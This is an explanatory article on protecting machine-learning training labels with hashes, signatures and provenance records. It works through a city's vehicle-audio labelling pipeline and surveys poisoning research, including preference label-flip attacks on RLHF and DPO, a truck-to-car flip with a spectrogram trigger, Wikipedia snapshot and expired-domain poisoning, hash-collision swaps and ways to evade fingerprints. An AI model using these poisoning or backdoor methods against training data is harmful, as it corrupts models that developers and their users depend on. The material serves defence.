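# Cryptographic integrity and provenance for training labels

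## Training labels, their path to the model and the tools that protect them

A training label is the answer a machine-learning model should learn to give for a particular item. In supervised learning, people examine each item, such as a photograph or a sound recording, and record what it contains. A training program then adjusts the model until its outputs agree with these labels. The labels are stored as short entries in ordinary files, which may pass through several organisations. Anyone who can edit a file before training starts can change what the model learns. Hash functions and digital signatures let the party that trains the model detect such edits and establish where the labels came from.

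### What a label is

In classification, a label names one class from a fixed list. For example, a recording of a passing truck carries the label "truck", and the training program penalises the model whenever it gives "truck" a low probability for that recording. The program relies on the label alone to determine the right answer, so if someone changes the label to "car", the program penalises the model for answering "truck".

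Preference training uses comparisons. Developers of language models often cannot write down what makes an answer good, so they show annotators a prompt and two answers and ask which answer is better. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, set out the usual mathematics. Every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$, and an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability

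$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

so that equal scores give a coin toss and a wide gap gives near-certainty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually fit a reward model, a network that estimates $r$, to many such comparisons and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves and minimises, for each pair,

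$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The loss falls when the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability, relative to the rejected one, than the reference model does.

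The annotator's only contribution to that formula is the choice of which answer counts as $y_w$. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) represent this choice as +1 or −1, so flipping a label changes the sign. For log-linear models, a simplified class that permits exact analysis, a flip shifts that pair's gradient (its contribution to the update of the model's parameters) by the same vector at every stage of training. Yang and colleagues use this to compute, before training, how much damage each possible flip could do, and an attacker with a copy of the dataset can do the same calculation.

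An *annotation record* is one annotator's judgement of one item, with its metadata. A *final label* is the label that training uses, and a script often computes it from several records. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a computation for a public set of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five annotators scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero on the scale. The team dropped any pair for which an annotator had found neither answer valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than 2, and otherwise rounded their average to the nearest whole number.

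Suppose three annotators each gave a score of 1, so the final label is 1. If someone changes one score to −1, the average falls to 0.33 and the final label becomes 0, a tie. The team does not train its reward models on ties, so this single edit removes the comparison from training, even though every value in the records is still allowed.

### From the annotator to the data loader

The example from here on is an invented project in which a city wants a model that recognises vehicles by sound. The city has 1,000,000 clips of traffic audio. Three annotators listen to each clip and each files one annotation record, which makes 3,000,000 records. A majority vote turns each clip's three records into one final label. A script then splits the final labels into 1,000 files, called shards, with 1,000 labels in each. Using three annotators and a majority vote is ordinary practice. *Robust Preference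 Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports the same arrangement for comparisons by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

Annotators are the first people who can write to a label. Each can write their own records, and any false records they file deliberately are there before checks on the files begin. Many developers never deal with annotators directly, because a vendor recruits and manages them. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. Scale AI managed the annotators for general, scientific and programming tasks, and Translated managed those for tasks in other languages. A vendor that hands over finished records can alter them before delivery.

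Annotators enter their judgements in an annotation platform, a web application that displays the items and stores the records in a database. HumanSignal's *User roles and permissions* lists what each role can do in one such product, Label Studio Enterprise. Annotators label the tasks in their own projects. Reviewers can also update annotations, and managers, administrators and the owner can import and export data as well. These rules apply to people who use the application, but a database administrator, at the developer or at a company that hosts the platform, may be able to write to the database tables directly.

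Export copies the records from the database into label files, typically in CSV or JSON format. Encord, another annotation platform, allows only the project administrator to export. This restriction no longer protects the labels once the file is on a disk, because a CSV file is plain text and anyone with write access to the folder can change "truck" to "car" in a text editor. Public traffic recordings are distributed in much the same form. The *DCASE 2024 Challenge Task 10 Development Dataset*, for instance, stores its labels in CSV files and splits its largest folders over several zip files.

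Aggregation reduces the three records for each clip to one final label. On Snorkel AI's platform, only developers and administrators can commit annotations to "ground truth", the set that counts as correct. Anyone who can edit the aggregation script can change what counts as correct for all million labels at once. To turn a unanimous "truck" into "car", an attacker has to change two of the three records before the vote, but only the final label after it.

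The shards then sit in cloud storage. Data engineers, automated jobs and storage administrators can all write to it, as can anyone who steals their credentials. Copying the shards to the machines that train the model also exposes them to tampering on the network. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane (2021) name both insiders and attackers who intercept data in transit as threats. They observe that people copy training data widely and authenticate it weakly, with "rarely more than an MD5 hash on a website".

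The data loader is the part of the training program that opens the shards, shuffles the labels and passes them to the model in batches. Software engineers can edit it. It usually contains a small table that maps class names to numbers, and an engineer who sets "truck" to the number for "car" relabels every truck in the project without changing any shard.

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI and other agencies from four countries. The guidance makes whoever acquires the data responsible for protecting it, from the moment of ingestion, against both insiders and attackers on the network.

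### The damage that 48 labels can do

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything generally needs access to a lot of data. A targeted attack, which affects only particular inputs, can succeed with a small number of well-chosen samples, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Dahme (2025) tried a targeted attack on traffic audio in *Poisoned Acoustics*.

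The recordings came from *MELAUDIS* (Parineh, 2024), which sorted vehicles on Melbourne streets into six types. Dahme kept about 9,600 single-vehicle clips, of which 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Dahme turned each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of the energy at each pitch over time, and trained a small convolutional network on the pictures. Dahme assumed an attacker who could write to any unsigned stage of the pipeline, and rated annotation CSVs, feature manifests (the lists of processed files) and the files that divide clips into training and test sets as the most exposed to label flipping. The attack changed randomly chosen truck labels in the training data to "car" and left the audio alone. Dahme ran each setting with three random seeds.

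| Truck labels changed | Share of all clips | Overall test accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% (88.4–100) |
| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% (83.8–100) |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% (92.0–99.4) |

With 48 changed labels, the network classified nearly every truck as a car, but its overall accuracy did not change. Dahme also stamped a bright square on the poisoned spectrograms as a hidden trigger that might cause the error on demand. The network misclassified 94.87% of trucks with or without the square.

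A little algebra explains why overall accuracy is such a poor alarm. Write $q_c$ for the share of test clips that belong to class $c$ and $a_c$ for the model's accuracy on that class. Overall accuracy is the weighted sum

$$A=\sum_c q_c\,a_c$$

If an attack lowers only $a_{\text{truck}}$, then $A$ falls by $q_{\text{truck}}$ times the fall in $a_{\text{truck}}$. Accuracy on trucks cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points, so $A$ cannot fall by more than $q_{\text{truck}}$, here 2.7 points, even if the model misses every truck. With the same mix of vehicles, the city's million clips would include 27,000 trucks.

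Dahme states the bound as $\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_{\max}\le\beta$, where $\beta$ is the class's share of the *training* examples, and claims it for every architecture and method of attack. This claim is too strong, because the loss depends on the class's share of the test set, and the bound also requires that the other classes have no net loss in accuracy. An attack that also trained the network to confuse cars with buses could lower accuracy by far more than 2.7 points. The bound does hold for an attack that affects only one rare class, and a team that tracks only overall accuracy could easily mistake the loss for ordinary variation between training runs.

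The experiment is weaker evidence than the algebra. It comes from a single-author preprint and uses one small network and three seeds, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. Dahme gives about 182 truck clips in the training set, so 192 of them could not have been changed at the 2% rate. The 94.87% figure equals 37 out of 39, which suggests that the test set held only about 39 trucks and that each one moved the result by more than two and a half points. A program that always answered "car" would score 84.4% on the same mix of clips, only 3.2 points below the network. Dahme also does not report how many trucks the network recognised before the attack. If it had recognised nearly all of them, losing 95.7% should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the table shows no drop. The clean network may already have been poor at recognising trucks, or gains on cars may have hidden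 the loss.

The phrase "0.5% of labels" also makes the attack look more powerful than it was, because those 48 labels were about 26% of the trucks in the training set. Dahme concedes that the small size of the class partly explains the result. In the city's project, 26% of the trucks would be about 7,100 labels, or about seven per shard, and almost 20,000 correct truck labels would remain. It is an open question whether a model would still learn the class from those.

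Flipping labels does not always reduce a classifier's accuracy much, even at high rates. *Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026) describes an attack on a classifier that separates live voices from fakes. Flipping the labels of 20% of the fake samples lowered its accuracy from 37.52% to 37.21%. This is weak evidence that the classifier resists label flips, because its accuracy was already low, but it does show that the effect depends on the model and the data.

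Per-class scores would have exposed the truck attack at once, and Dahme lists them among the controls that catch label flips. They would also have caught the run with the bright square, since the network misread unmarked trucks too. But the scores are available only after training, and they show that a class has failed without showing which labels someone changed. By the same algebra, if an attacker corrupts only the trucks from one junction, accuracy on all trucks can fall by no more than that junction's share of them, provided the other trucks are unaffected. A cryptographic check, such as Dahme's proposal to hash each clip's label together with its identifier and files, runs before training and does not depend on how rare the class is.

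### Checksums, hash functions and signatures

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a file to detect accidental damage. CRC-32, which zip files use, produces 32 bits and misses random corruption in about one in four billion cases. It does not protect against deliberate tampering. Its arithmetic is linear, so an attacker who has changed "truck" to "car" can calculate four more bytes that restore the original checksum and put them in a field that no program reads.

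A cryptographic hash function also turns an input of any length into a short output, the *digest*, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used function SHA-256. Its designers aim to defeat deliberate attempts to match a digest. NIST's *Hash Functions*, from the US standards institute, lists three properties:

- Preimage resistance: given a digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
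- Second-preimage resistance: given an input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest.

Second-preimage resistance matters when an attacker acts after the city has recorded an honest shard's digest. Suppose that a month later, a thief with stolen storage credentials wants to replace that shard with a poisoned one. The poisoned shard must have the same digest as the original, and finding such a shard takes around $2^n$ attempts for an $n$-bit digest.

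Collision resistance matters when the attacker supplies the file. A dishonest vendor can generate many trivially different versions of an honest shard and of a poisoned one, then look for an honest version and a poisoned version that share a digest. The vendor delivers the honest version and swaps in the poisoned one after the city has inspected the file and recorded its digest. This search is far easier than matching a digest fixed in advance, because any matching pair will do. Among $k$ files there are about $k^2/2$ pairs, so with an $n$-bit digest a match becomes likely after roughly $2^{n/2}$ files.

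NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against collisions, which means that finding one takes about $2^{128}$ attempts. Its strength against second preimages is 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. If each label takes up 64 bytes, a shard of 1,000 labels has 1,000 blocks, so the logarithm is about 10 and the strength is about 246 bits. Neither attack is feasible, so a project that uses SHA-256 can ignore the difference between the two strengths.

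With older hash functions, whether a use is safe depends on this difference. SHA-1 has less than 80 bits of strength against collisions but close to 160 against second preimages. Route Fifty's *NIST says agencies should begin move to stronger hashing tools* (2006) reported NIST's advice to stop using SHA-1 for signatures, time stamps and other purposes that need collision resistance, while some other uses could continue. NIST disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013. MD5, which Stokes and colleagues found on dataset websites, is weaker still. An ordinary computer can find MD5 collisions very quickly, although nobody has shown a practical second-preimage attack. MD5 might therefore still stop the thief in the example, but it would not stop the vendor.

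The NSA recommends "checksums and cryptographic hashes" together for detecting tampering, but only the hash resists a deliberate attacker, and only if the attacker cannot also overwrite the recorded digest. Anyone can compute SHA-256, so an attacker who can overwrite both a shard and the digest stored beside it can write a new digest that matches the altered shard.

Digital signatures deal with that problem by adding a secret. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a shard, a program hashes it and combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. To verify the shard, another program hashes it again and uses the public key to check the new digest against the signature. If any label has changed, the digest differs and the check fails. The thief can still overwrite the signature, but without the private key cannot produce one that passes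 the check, as long as the verifier has the genuine public key.

A signature covers only a shard's digest, so it is also valid for any other shard with the same digest. A vendor who has found a collision between an honest shard and a poisoned one can have the honest shard signed and attach the signature to the poisoned one. According to Route Fifty's *Guidelines released for secure use of digital signatures, hashing* (2009), a reliable signature requires that the signer keep the key private and that the hash be unique to each message. Stokes and colleagues have the user of a dataset verify the creator's signature first and then check that the signed hashes match the data. NSA recommends signing the original version of a dataset, including RLHF data, and having each person who later revises the data sign the revision. It also recommends quantum-resistant signature algorithms.

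### Five properties of a trustworthy label set

The word "integrity" covers several claims that need different evidence. NSA's guidance, for example, defines it to include both the origin of the data and the absence of unexpected changes in transit. For labels, there are five useful properties to separate. *Unchanged bytes* means that a file is bit-for-bit identical to the one whose digest was recorded earlier. *Authorship* means that the stated party made the record: annotator 17 did label this clip "truck", and nobody else filed the judgement under that name. *Completeness* means that no record is missing. Signatures on single records cannot establish this, because deleting 7,000 truck records leaves every remaining signature valid. *Currency* means that the set is the latest version. A shard from March can have a valid signature and still contain errors that the city corrected in June.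 *Provenance* means that the history of a label is on record, from the original judgements through every later step. If the three records for a clip read "truck", "truck" and "car", and the signed shard reads "car", then something went wrong during aggregation that the shard's signature does not reveal. None of the five properties makes a label correct, because all of them can hold when an annotator mistakes the sound of a bus for a truck and signs the record.

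## Hash pinning and the claim that a file is unchanged

Unchanged bytes is the easiest of the five properties to check. The usual method is *hash pinning*, in which a team records a file's expected digest in advance and rejects the file if its digest differs.

### Pinning one shard

Take shard 417 of the city's project, a CSV file with 1,000 final labels of 64 bytes each, or 64,000 bytes in all.

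1. As soon as the aggregation script has written the shard, it computes the shard's SHA-256 digest, which tools usually print as 64 hexadecimal characters.
2. An engineer stores the digest, with the shard's name and length, in the repository that contains the training code.
3. Weeks later, the training job downloads the shard from cloud storage.
4. The job hashes the bytes that it received.
5. It compares the result with the stored digest.
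6. If the two are equal, the job goes on to read the labels. If they differ, it stops.

Changing even one character of a file changes about half of the digest's 256 bits, so an attacker who changes one "truck" label to "car" has almost no chance of matching the original digest by luck. Careless comparison is a bigger danger. An engineer who checks only the first eight characters by eye compares 32 bits, and an attacker can find a poisoned shard that matches those bits after about four billion attempts, which takes a graphics card seconds. A job that logs a warning about a mismatch and then continues still uses the altered file, just as it would without the check.

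A matching SHA-256 digest makes it practically certain that the bytes the job hashed are identical to the bytes from which someone computed the expected digest. It does not establish any of the other four properties or show that the labels are correct. If a bug in the aggregation script had relabeled buses as trucks, the city would have pinned the wrong labels and every later check would pass.

An attacker can exploit this by altering the data before its hash is pinned. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do so with Wikipedia, whose periodic snapshots are used in many language datasets. The snapshot program visits articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and vandalise the article just before. Even if editors repair the article soon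 afterwards, the snapshot keeps the vandalised text, and a digest of the snapshot would verify that text as unchanged. Without editing any articles themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, assuming no bans or limits on editing.

### Where the expected digest comes from

A digest kept in a text file beside shard 417 will catch a failing disk or an interrupted download, but not a thief who can overwrite both files. Fisa (2026), in *Caleta*, makes the same point about model files. Caleta is a program that starts language models on a user's own computer, and it accepts a file $a$ only if

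$$|a|=b\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{SHA256}(a)=h$$

where $b$ is the expected length and $h$ the expected digest. Both values come from a text file that Caleta does not authenticate, so Fisa has the program mark its verification reports "integrity only". The preprint has had no peer review, but this point follows from the formula and needs no experiment.

The digest must therefore be stored where the thief cannot change it. If the city keeps it in the code repository and requires a second engineer to approve every change there, stolen storage credentials are no longer enough to alter the file unnoticed. For outside data, the city can take the digest from the publisher's website and the file from a faster mirror. The mirror's operator then cannot alter the file without being detected, although the publisher still can.

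Many publishers release no digest. A team can instead hash the first copy it downloads and pin that hash, which exposes later changes but not tampering that occurred before the download. NSA recommends inspecting a dataset before ingesting it and signing it on ingestion, which is the same idea with a signature instead of a bare digest.

### What common tools check

The torchvision library, part of the PyTorch project, downloads standard image datasets. In release 0.14.1, its download function compares the file's MD5 digest with an expected one and raises an error if they differ. According to a comment in the code, the developers are "not using the MD5 checksum for cryptography", which lets the library run on systems that forbid MD5 for security purposes. The expected digest is optional. The classes for well-known collections such as CIFAR-10 supply one, but when a caller leaves it out, the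 function accepts any file with the right name. If that file is already on the disk, the function prints "Using downloaded and verified file" after checking only that the file exists.

A greater risk is that the same function retries failed HTTPS downloads over plain HTTP, which is neither encrypted nor authenticated. An attacker on the network can block the first attempt and answer the second with a different file. That file must pass an MD5 check if the caller supplied a digest; otherwise, the function accepts it unchecked. Tonic, a library for data from event-based sensors, includes a SHA-256 check modelled on newer torchvision code. According to its documentation, torchvision's developers strongly recommend the switch from MD5.

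TensorFlow Datasets, Google's library of ready-made datasets, uses SHA-256. A text file in the code for each dataset lists the address, size and digest of the dataset's downloads, and the library stops on a mismatch. It accepts a download that is missing from the list unless the user turns on a stricter rule.

Hugging Face hosts a very large number of public datasets, each in a repository managed by Git, the version-control program. Git identifies every saved version, or commit, by a SHA-1 digest that covers all its files. For a large file, Git stores a short pointer containing the SHA-256 digest of the real content. A user can pin a dataset by giving a commit identifier. Without one, Hugging Face's `datasets` library uses the newest version. A branch name does not pin the dataset, because the owner can move the branch to a different commit. Even a pinned commit only determines which version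 the user requests. By default, the library does not check downloaded files against their digests, so the user relies on the server to send the right bytes.

DVC, a tool that tracks large data files alongside code, always records an MD5 digest for each tracked file in a small text file that the team commits to Git. But for most kinds of storage, it does not hash files again after downloading them unless the user turns on verification.

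Croissant, a format for describing datasets from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a `sha256` field for files, but the field does not always contain a usable digest. In 2024, descriptions that Hugging Face generated automatically contained the URL of a GitHub discussion where the repository's digest should have been. A team that depends on any of these tools should change one byte of a test file and see whether the training job stops.

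### What MD5 and SHA-1 collisions allow

MD5, which torchvision and DVC use, and SHA-1, which Git uses, have known weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Both functions read a file in 64-byte blocks and update a short internal state after each block. In a collision, two files contain different runs of blocks that lead to the same state. If the files are identical from there on, their digests are identical too.

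In the simpler kind of collision, both files must also begin identically, and they differ only in a few blocks of random-looking bytes. A *chosen-prefix* collision is far more useful for poisoning labels. The dishonest vendor writes two beginnings, one with honest labels and one with poisoned labels, computes blocks that bring the hash function to the same internal state after each, and adds the same ending to both. An ordinary computer can do this for MD5. Researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam published the first SHA-1 collision, between two PDF files, in 2017. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in 2020 and estimated the cost of renting the graphics cards at about $45,000.

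The computed blocks are binary noise that the vendor has to hide somewhere. In a CSV file, they would appear as a garbled row, which a strict parser would reject. Parquet and zip files have regions that most programs never read, so the vendor can put the noise there without changing any labels. Since 2017, Git has used a version of SHA-1 that detects files made with the known collision methods, so those methods no longer work against Git.

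Collision attacks do not help the thief who arrives after the city has pinned its own genuine shard, because the thief needs a second preimage, which is still impractical to find even for MD5. An old MD5 pin for CIFAR-10 therefore still protects users against a hijacked mirror, provided that whoever made the original file did not prepare a second file with the same hash. A new project has no reason to rely on that condition, because SHA-256 is available in the same libraries.

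### Captions pinned to changing images

Pinning is hardest when different parties hold the label and the item. Many large image datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, because copying billions of pictures would cost too much or raise legal and privacy problems. The publisher distributes a list of pairs $(url_i, c_i)$, where $c_i$ is the caption or label, and each user downloads the images. If the picture at an address changes from a cat to a traffic sign, the list still matches its digest, but the unchanged label is now false.

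Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could cause this cheaply. When a website owner lets a domain name lapse, anyone can buy it and serve new pictures from the old addresses. For no more than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images. The researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset they studied and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server answered every request with "not found".

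They measured the damage on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, kept the original captions, and trained a model that matches images with text. In one experiment, they got the model to misclassify a particular image in 60% of cases. In another, they got a safety filter to flag a particular image as unsafe in over 90%.

Their proposed defence is to pin each image. The publisher adds a digest $h_i = H(x_i)$ of the image $x_i$ as it was when the publisher collected it, and the user's download program discards any image with a different digest. This stops the attack completely, but it also discards a great deal of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original images of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the set again in 2023:

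| Conceptual Captions 3M | Images | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Original set, 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online, 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online, digest matches | 1.1 million | 33% |
| Still online, digest differs | 1.8 million | 55% |

Of the images still online, 62% failed the check. Websites resize images, crop them, save them in another format or replace them with sharper versions, all of which change the digest. To look for real attacks on this dataset, the researchers searched for domains with a new registration date and altered images. Comparing exact digests flagged two domains that comparing visual similarity had not. Both were false alarms, because the original owners had briefly let the registration lapse and had re-encoded their images. The similarity comparison flagged one domain, where a speculator was serving advertisements. The researchers found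 no sign of a deliberate attack in this dataset or LAION-400M.

A user who requires matching hashes keeps a third of the original pairs, while one who accepts mismatches keeps nearly nine tenths but cannot tell an attacker's picture from a resized one. As a compromise, COYO-700M supplies perceptual hashes, which stay much the same when a picture changes slightly. But an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

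Publishers responded, and by the 2024 version of the paper six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and both Conceptual Captions sets, came with SHA-256 digests of their images. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the download program that accounted for about three quarters of the traffic they had logged, an option to check the digests. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no such digests.

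A digest also has no effect until a program checks the file against it. FaceScrub and PubFig, older datasets that link photographs of faces to names, both supply digests, though PubFig has done so only since version 1.2. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found one per dataset that could verify the digests, and PubFig's required a separate command to do so. LAION's earlier digests covered the text of the image's address and caption, so they could reveal an edited label but not a changed image.

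The digest also has to be computed from the same bytes that the annotator or captioning program saw. A publisher who waits until release day to compute digests may pin an attacker's picture instead. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images. The surest way to hash the right bytes is to keep a copy of them, as the city does with its audio, wherever law and storage allow it.

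### Why a similarity fingerprint misses a flipped label

A team that is tired of false alarms may be drawn to fingerprints that measure how much two datasets have in common. Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, from a security company, is a prototype of this kind. It hashes every data point, which turns the dataset into a set of hash values, and then condenses the set with a method called MinHash. In its textbook form, MinHash applies, say, 400 different hash functions to the whole set and keeps only the smallest value that each one produces. For two datasets $A$ and $B$, the chance that they agree on any one of these values is

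$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is the number of data points they share divided by the number that occur in either. The fraction of the 400 values that agree is therefore an estimate of $J$, with an error of about 5 percentage points. Trail of Bits tried it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The full training set and half of it have a true similarity of 50%, and the fingerprints gave 52.5%.

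This is useful for finding out whether two models learned from roughly the same data. It cannot show that labels are unaltered. Suppose the city fingerprints its million final labels, each hashed together with the identifier of its clip, and someone flips one. The two sets share 999,999 records out of 1,000,001, so the chance that all 400 values still agree is

$$\left(\frac{999{,}999}{1{,}000{,}001}\right)^{400}\approx 0.9992$$

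and the fingerprint misses the flip more than 99.9% of the time. An exact digest of the same file would change with certainty.

A larger attack that flips 7,100 labels at random, enough to mislabel 26% of the city's trucks, lowers $J$ to about 98.6% and would almost certainly change at least one of the fingerprint's 400 values. But those values depend on at most 400 records. An attacker who can run the same program can identify and avoid those records, then drop the few flips that would create a new smallest value. The attacker can still make thousands of other flips without changing the fingerprint.

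### From the check to the training run

Even a strict check with SHA-256 covers only the bytes that the program hashed. Many programs hash a file, close it, and reopen it to load the data. Someone with write access can replace the file in between, so that the program trains on bytes it never checked. Fisa lists this among the problems that Caleta leaves unsolved. In PyTorch's torchvision, an attacker can have much more time to replace the data. Its download function hashes the compressed archive, and another function reopens the archive and unpacks it. Neither hashes the unpacked files, which training runs may read for months.

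For label files, the job can easily avoid this problem by reading the shard into memory once, hashing that copy and taking the labels from the same copy. Shard 417 is only 64 KB, and all 1,000 shards come to 64 MB, which any computer can hold in memory and hash in well under a minute. After the read, changing the file in storage no longer affects that run, though the data loader can still go wrong, for example if its table of class numbers has been altered.

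The recordings take longer to hash. If each clip takes up 1 MB, the city has a terabyte of audio, and a job may read it many times during training. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing an 8.6 GB language model on the main processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At that slowest rate, about 0.33 GB per second, hashing all the audio once would take 50 minutes unless the job hashed several files at once. Some training systems also move data straight from storage to the graphics processor (GPU), so the main processor never has the bytes to hash.

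Sentry does the hashing on the GPU, after the data has arrived there and before training uses it. An ordinary digest would be awkward at this point, because it depends on the order of the data and training jobs shuffle their data. Sentry uses a *lattice hash*, which adds up the digests of the individual samples:

$$H(\{M_1,\dots,M_k\})=\sum_{i=1}^{k}h(M_i)\bmod q$$

Here $h$ is an ordinary hash function. Sentry splits its output into 16-bit numbers, and the addition treats each number separately, with $q=2^{16}$. The order of the samples does not affect the sum. If the data comes from several providers, Sentry keeps a running sum for each. After the last batch, it compares each sum with the digest that its provider signed.

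Gan and Ghodsi compared this with hashing on a 64-core processor, using CIFAR-10 (50,000 small images) and HellaSwag (about 40,000 short texts). Loading, checking and preparing the data together ran up to 27 times faster for the images and 10 times faster for the texts. With batches of 32, authentication's share of the total time fell from 41% to 13% for images and from 76% to 5% for texts. Going from one data provider to 128 added 15% to the authentication time. These results are good, but the datasets are small. The CIFAR-10 images total about 154 MB, so the experiment does not show how Sentry would perform when terabytes must be read from disk.

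Sentry can report a mismatch only after the model has trained on every sample once, because the sum is not complete until the last batch. The team then has to throw away that training, and the sum alone does not reveal which sample changed. Checking a pinned shard's hash catches the change before training starts and narrows the search to 1,000 labels.

The length of the sum is a more serious worry. Sentry's sum is 64 bytes long, whereas a demonstration of the same construction by Asecuritysite, a cryptography teaching site, produces one of 2,048 bytes. Sums need the extra length because an attacker can alter many samples slightly and look for a combination of changes that cancel out. A method the cryptographer David Wagner published in 2002 finds one in roughly $2^{\,t+n/(1+t)}$ steps, given $2^t$ alterable samples and a sum of $n$ bits. For Sentry's 512 bits and about half a million alterable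 clips ($t=19$), that is around $2^{45}$ steps, which is feasible on a few graphics cards. For a 2,048-byte sum, the attack is infeasible however many samples can be altered. This is an estimate from the general formula, not a demonstrated attack on Sentry, but a team that adopted the design would be wise to use the longer sum.

A digest computed only from the raw data does not protect the label. Gan and Ghodsi describe each data point as raw data, a label, a source identifier and a digest, and they compute the digest from the raw data, which for an image is the array of its pixel values. On that description, someone could change "truck" to "car" on every truck in the dataset and each digest would still match. The provider would have to hash the label together with the raw data to make the change detectable.

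## The form of a record and the link between label and item

To protect a label together with its recording, a program must hash both, and it can hash only bytes. A file is already a sequence of bytes, but a program must first convert the values in a database record into bytes. If two programs convert the same values into different bytes, the check raises false alarms. An attacker can also replace one set of values with another without changing the digest if a program converts both sets into the same bytes.

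### Equal labels with different digests

Suppose the city's annotation platform exports this record, in which `start` is the time in seconds at which the vehicle becomes audible:

```
{"label": "truck", "clip": "clip1", "start": 4.50}
```

A script loads the record and saves it again:

```
{"clip":"clip1","start":4.5,"label":"truck"}
```

Both lines hold the same three values, because key order and the spaces between keys don't affect the data in JSON. But the platform's line is 50 bytes long and the script's is 44, so their SHA-256 digests differ. A job that had pinned the platform's version would reject the script's.

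Text that looks identical on screen can consist of different bytes. The "é" in an annotator's name can be one character, which takes two bytes in UTF-8, or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, which takes three. The bytes of a CSV file also change if a program uses Windows line endings instead of Unix ones, or if a database returns the rows in a different order, which it may do when the query doesn't specify one.

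Parquet files are worse. The format stores a table column by column in compressed blocks, and the file usually ends with the version of the library that wrote it. Upgrading the library or switching the compression method changes every shard's digest even though no label has changed. Engineers who see a thousand harmless mismatches after each upgrade will soon replace the pins without checking the files, and an attacker's edit can go through in the same batch.

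The easiest remedy is to leave the file unchanged. *RDF Dataset Canonicalization and Hash Working Group*, an explainer from the web standards body W3C, notes that a recipient who uses a file as it arrived need only check its hash. Lundblade (2026), in *CBOR Serialization and Determinism*, a draft standard for a binary data format, requires a fixed encoding when the parties each rebuild the signed data instead of sending the exact bytes. The city can therefore keep shard 417 exactly as the aggregation script wrote it and check it before converting it to another format.

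Sometimes the original bytes no longer exist. A platform might sign each record, store its values in database columns, and export them a year later through new software. The city then needs a *canonical form*, a rule that gives every record exactly one byte representation.

### A canonical form for JSON

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define such a rule for JSON. Their document, RFC 8785, is informational and has no status as an internet standard, but several open-source libraries implement it. A program that follows it does five things:

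1. It removes the whitespace between keys, values and punctuation.
2. It writes each number as JavaScript would print it, so 4.50 becomes 4.5.
3. It writes each string with a fixed set of escape codes, so `\u0042` becomes a plain B.
4. It sorts the keys of every object, including objects inside other objects.
5. It encodes the result in UTF-8.

Both versions of the city's record then become the same 44 bytes, with the same digest:

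```
{"clip":"clip1","label":"truck","start":4.5}
```

The record can carry its own signature in an extra field and still be readable JSON. To verify the signature, a program removes that field, puts the rest of the record into canonical form and checks the signature against the result.

JCS treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. A program that reads the identifier 9007199254740993 rounds it to 9007199254740992, so the records of two clips with those identifiers could have the same canonical form and digest. RFC 8785 therefore requires applications to store such numbers as strings.

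Duplicate keys are more dangerous. An attacker can take a signed truck record and insert a second label:

```
{"label":"car","label":"truck"}
```

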